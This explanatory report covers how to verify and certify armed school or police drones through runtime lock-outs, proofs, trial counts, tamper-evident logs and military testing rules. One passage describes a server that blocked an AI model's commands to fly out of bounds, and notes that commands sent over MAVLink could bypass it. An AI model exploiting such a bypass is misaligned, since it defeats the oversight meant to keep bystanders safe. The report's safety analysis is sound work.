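A firing lock-out has to intervene, and engineers have tested software that does. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a program on an F-16 fighter jet checked a human pilot's commands against limits on altitude, acceleration and location. It left safe commands alone and changed unsafe ones as little as possible. Another design, Simplex, switches from a complex, unverified controller to a simple, verified one when a monitor detects danger. *SOTER* (2018) applied this design to a surveillance drone and returned control to the complex controller once it was safe to do so.

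A weapon is easier to make safe than an aircraft because it only has to be locked. But the monitor has to be independent of everything else. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes putting the monitor for a family of German research aircraft on a reprogrammable chip, with a formal guarantee that it would not interfere with normal operation. That protects the aircraft from the monitor, but an armed drone also needs a guarantee that a fault in the flight software can't unlock the trigger.

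Every firing command must also pass through the monitor. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), a server checks the commands of an AI model flying a drone. In all 62 core trials in which the model ordered the drone out of its permitted area, the server blocked the command. But commands sent by another program over MAVLink, a common protocol for controlling drones, would have bypassed the server. *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (2026) covers verified checkers for MAVLink messages, which could help close this gap. Putting the lock on the wire to the trigger would be safer still, because no message could bypass it.

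The monitor also needs a rule for missing information. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) describes a monitor for groups of drones that reports "unknown" when communications fail, instead of giving the all-clear. A firing lock-out should prevent firing whenever the monitor reports "unknown".

Engineers usually combine proof with testing, even for a small monitor. Drones at NASA's Langley Research Center flew with monitors that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. According to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), the engineers had a proof that the monitors' code was correct but relied on randomised tests to show the monitors would not crash or use too much memory.

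### Whether proof is still the hard part

Proofs about software used to take specialists months or years. AI now writes machine-checked proofs of hard theorems, so proving that a small trigger controller follows the four rules should no longer be a serious obstacle. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a separate program checks every step of the proof.

Making sure the rule itself is right is harder. The link rule above is wrong. It only requires the weapon to be locked at some point in every half second while the link is down, so a controller could keep locking and unlocking it and fire in between. The correct rule would keep the weapon locked from half a second after the link drops until the link returns and the pilot authorises a new shot. An AI could prove that a controller obeys the faulty rule, and the proof checker would accept the proof.

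A weapon that never fires satisfies all four rules, so the specification must also require it to fire promptly when the operator has authorised a shot and nothing forbids it.

AI can help here by suggesting awkward cases, but some raise policy questions. If the link drops during a shock, should the current stop at once, even though the attacker may get up? If two people are standing close together, does an authorisation to shock one cover a shot that might hit the other? The officials responsible for the drone, not the programmers, should decide these questions.

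Experience with verified software suggests that most remaining mistakes are in the assumptions behind the proof. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three formally verified systems for coordinating computers and found 16 bugs, which came from false assumptions, mostly about the interface between verified and unverified code. Similarly, Volocopter's monitors needed the most rework where they connected to their environment. Baumeister and colleagues could keep the same specification for simulation and flight, but they had to connect the monitor to each new environment separately.

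On a drone, many of these assumptions concern its sensors. Engineers could prove that a weapon stays locked whenever the drone calculates that it is outside the school grounds. But *Computing on the Fly* warns that false GPS signals can make a drone miscalculate its position. The drone could then fire in the street even though the proof was valid.

Some claims can't be written as precise rules. A person understands "Never fire at someone who is surrendering," but nobody knows how to define surrender in terms of the pixels in a camera image. Engineers have to rely on testing for such claims.

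### How many tests are enough

Suppose a drone hurts the wrong person in a fraction p of its uses. The chance that it makes no such mistake in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than p. To find the boundary, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms:

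n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, which gives

p ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, testers can be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below about 1% after 300 trials without a failure. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total.

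Even if each of Mithril's 25 demonstrations counted as an independent trial and none went wrong, the failure rate could be as high as 11%. The drone server's 62 refusals, taken as test results alone, are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 5%. Because that server follows fixed rules, a proof could establish much more than the trials did, but trials would still be needed to test whether a pilot or an image classifier picks the right person.

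The same arithmetic applies to safety monitors. In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026), engineers calculated that a separate monitor could keep hazardous failures below one in ten million flight hours, but only if its coverage was above 99.91%. If coverage means the share of dangerous faults that the monitor catches, then to verify that coverage, testers would have to introduce more than 3,300 faults and see it catch every one. The engineers had not yet tested the monitor on real hardware.

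The error rate required depends on how often drones confront people. If each of 100,000 schools had one false alarm a century, drones would respond to about 1,000 false alarms a year. If they hurt someone in 1 in 100 of those responses, they would hurt about ten innocent people a year. At 1 in 10,000, they would hurt about one a decade.

Running 30,000 drills would be expensive but possible. If each took ten minutes, one site working eight hours a day would need about two and a half years, and ten sites would need three months. A drill tests whether the drone's pilot recognises surrender only if someone surrenders. Hitting the right person, sparing bystanders and recognising surrender each need enough relevant trials, though a well-designed drill could test more than one.

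### Why drills and simulations fall short

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand drills with the same five actors in the same corridor are not independent, because anything that makes the pilot's task easy in one will make it easy in the others. They may provide only as much evidence as a few dozen varied drills. Drills also differ from real use, because actors don't panic like students who think they are about to die, and testers can't ethically fire pepper gel at children to test where it lands.

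Attackers also adapt. Someone who has read about the drones might wear a police jacket or hide among fleeing students. If the tests included neither tactic, 30,000 successes would be little evidence of how the drone would perform against them.

Simulations make large numbers of trials practical, but they contain only what their designers thought of. A simulated student might always surrender with both hands in the air, while a real one might freeze, lie down or hold up a phone. Such omissions matter more when the system uses AI. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that when testers can't inspect how an AI component works, they don't know how it will perform in untested scenarios. Simulations are therefore much better for finding failures than for showing that failures are rare.

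Police could get more realistic evidence from the unarmed drones they already fly. On real calls, an operator would press a button when they would have fired, and independent reviewers would later judge from all the available video whether firing would have been right. The test itself would hurt nobody, and the people on camera would not be acting. But the operators would know that the button did nothing, and few calls would involve an armed attacker, so this could supplement drills but not replace them.

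### Whether operators refuse bad shots

The rule of three also shows how many drills with wrong advice an operator needs. A pilot who refuses all 20 bad shots in a set of drills could still have a true error rate of 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 refusals in a row. A company could reach that number by combining the results of 15 pilots, but the average could hide one pilot who fires too readily.

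Good results would also apply only to the screen, software and staffing used in the drills. The guidebook describes the Department of Defense's own measures of how well people work with autonomous systems as neither comprehensive nor mature, so a school district is unlikely to find a ready-made test.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

Investigators need to know what the operator saw, what the software suggested, who authorised the shot, when anyone pressed stop, and which software version was running. According to Friedman and colleagues, Axon itself proposed that Project ION should verify every user's identity and log all activity.

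A log is more trustworthy if each entry includes a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. Someone who edits one entry would have to recalculate every later hash to hide the change. The drone should also send the latest hash to an outside body, such as a court or an inspector general, every few seconds. Otherwise someone with full access could rewrite the whole log undetected.

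This protects entries after the drone has made them, but it doesn't show that they are true or that the drone recorded everything. A confirmation code in the log, for instance, doesn't prove that a person thought about the shot. The server in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* rejected every forged code but accepts any code that someone obtained legitimately.

Axon could also have a conflict of interest. It sells police a system for storing digital evidence, so it could end up holding the main record of whether its own weapon malfunctioned. An independent copy of that record would remove most of this concern.

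### Intruders and updates

An armed drone should accept only commands that carry a valid cryptographic signature. MAVLink supports signing but doesn't require it. The buyer should also pay outside experts to try to take control of the drone, steal a pilot's login and get past the lock-out. The rule of three doesn't apply to these attempts, because real intruders look for weaknesses the testers missed. The tests therefore have to be repeated as new methods of attack appear.

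Securing the drone against intrusion can make it less available. An attacker with a radio jammer could cut the link, and the weapon would then lock itself as designed. Locking is still the better choice because, as Devitt argues about military drones, a drone that loses its communications may no longer have enough information to justify acting and may have to withdraw. But since somebody could disable the drones this way, schools should keep plans that don't depend on them.

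Software updates can invalidate earlier test results. A new version of the targeting software might recognise guns better but mistake more phones for guns, and no manufacturer will repeat 30,000 trials for every monthly release. A separate lock-out makes updates easier to manage, since its proof remains valid as long as neither the lock-out nor its connections change. After every update, the manufacturer needs to test the recognition software on a fixed set of old cases and a fresh set the software has never processed. The buyer should have the right to refuse an update until those results are available.

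### The US military's testing rules

The most detailed American rules on testing such weapons are military. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), explicitly covers non-lethal force. It requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, repeated cybersecurity tests, protection against tampering, and certified training for operators. After any change, testers must check that critical safety features still work.

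Three senior officials must approve the plan for most autonomous weapons before development begins, and three must approve the finished weapon before troops use it. An autonomous Taser drone would need both approvals, because the exemption for non-lethal weapons covers only those used against objects. A drone that attacks only people an operator has selected would not need them, but it would still need testing. The directive doesn't let the operator make that selection by choosing a general class of targets in advance, so a drone with a standing instruction would need both approvals.

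A substantial change in a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings triggers a new review. Under a similar rule for schools, Mithril would need new approval before using drones designed to stop gunmen against students with knives.

The directive has weaknesses as a model. It requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended but gives no number. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, noted that the previous version used the stronger word "ensure". The "appropriate levels of human judgment" that the weapons must allow also have no agreed definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) explains that in 2016 American diplomats described the phrase as deliberately vague, since the right level depends on the circumstances. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases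 of urgent military need.

Outsiders can't easily check how well the reviews work, because officials declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through them. A city council that adopted the same tests would need to publish the results.

The directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it doesn't cover a sheriff or a school. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it doesn't cover the CIA either. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that in June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, so the directive's details may have changed.

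### Standards for Tasers

Technical standards for Tasers deal mainly with electricity. In 2015 the International Electrotechnical Commission published a method for measuring the output of electroshock weapons, and an American standard from 2017 sets electrical limits. A laboratory can use these to check the dose rule, but they don't cover whether a drone's probes hit the right person or whether a remote operator sees that the person is standing on a staircase.

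In Britain, the Home Office authorises less-lethal weapons for police after technical tests and an assessment by an independent medical committee. The same weapon on a drone would raise different medical questions, such as how people fall when nobody is close enough to help, so approval of the hand-held version shouldn't carry over automatically.

### Safety cases for driverless cars

Makers of driverless cars faced a similar question, because their cars have no driver to correct mistakes. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, which depends on what a person can do while the machine is running, from indirect control, which rests on trust in the machine's performance. In 2018 the US Department of Transportation stopped assuming that an automated vehicle needs a human driver, though some states still required one.

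Many developers now organise their evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for driverless vehicles should cover.

A safety case for a school drone might start from the claim that it will not hurt anyone who isn't attacking. That claim would need a proof that the lock-out works, trials showing that pilots identify people correctly, and records showing that the staff on duty have passed those trials. The main benefit of a safety case is that it makes gaps visible. If the argument assumes that the wireless link works in every corridor, an assessor can ask for measurements from that school.

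Driverless cars have a large advantage because they can collect evidence in normal use. In 2016 researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, used the same reasoning as the rule of three to calculate that these cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had passed 100 million miles by 2025. School drones may go years without a real attack, so their safety case would have to rely much more on proofs and drills.

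A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a fire on a British Nimrod patrol aircraft killed all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. The manufacturer of an armed drone would also be tempted to argue from a clean record, so someone it doesn't pay should try to prove the argument wrong.

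### Who certifies armed drones now

It is unclear whether any organization certifies the force used by armed drones in policing or schools. None of the main American rules seems to require such certification. The Federal Aviation Administration doesn't regulate flight inside a school, and California's AB 481 requires a public vote but no technical test. Axon's ethics board set no pass marks for the tests and audit it wanted, and its plan never took effect.

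A state that pays for school drones could fill this gap without creating a new agency. It could require a safety case as a condition of funding, name an independent laboratory to examine the case, and publish the laboratory's report. The table shows what the laboratory could establish.

| Claim | Method | Evidence needed | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon never fires without a fresh authorisation | Model checking; a verified lock on the trigger | A proof that outsiders can rerun, and a review of the rule itself | Whether the person really thought about the decision |
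| It stops on command | Proof; timing tests on the real hardware | Measured delays, including over a poor link | Nothing can recall gel in the air or instantly stop a fast drone |
| It locks when the link drops | Proof; cutting and jamming the link on purpose | The lock holding at every stage of an attack | Where the aircraft comes down, and who then stops the attacker |
| It never exceeds the set dose | Proof; laboratory measurement | Electrical output within limits, even after a fault | How a particular person's body reacts |
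| It hits the right person and spares bystanders | Varied, independent trials | About 30,000 without a failure to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Performance amid real panic or against new tactics |
| The operator or software recognises surrender | Staged surrenders; reviewed footage from unarmed flights | As many relevant trials for the same error rate | Gestures that nobody included |
| Operators refuse bad shots | Unannounced drills with wrong advice | About 300 refusals in a row to show a rate below 1% | What they do when children are dying |
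| Nobody can secretly alter the log | Linked entries, with hashes held by an outside body | Failed attempts by outsiders to change it | Events that the drone never recorded |
| Intruders can't take control | Signed commands; repeated attempts to break in | Reports from independent testers, with proof of repairs | Attacks that nobody has tried |
| Updates don't undo earlier results | Mandatory retesting before release | New proofs where needed, and results on old and new cases | Faults that neither set of cases reveals |
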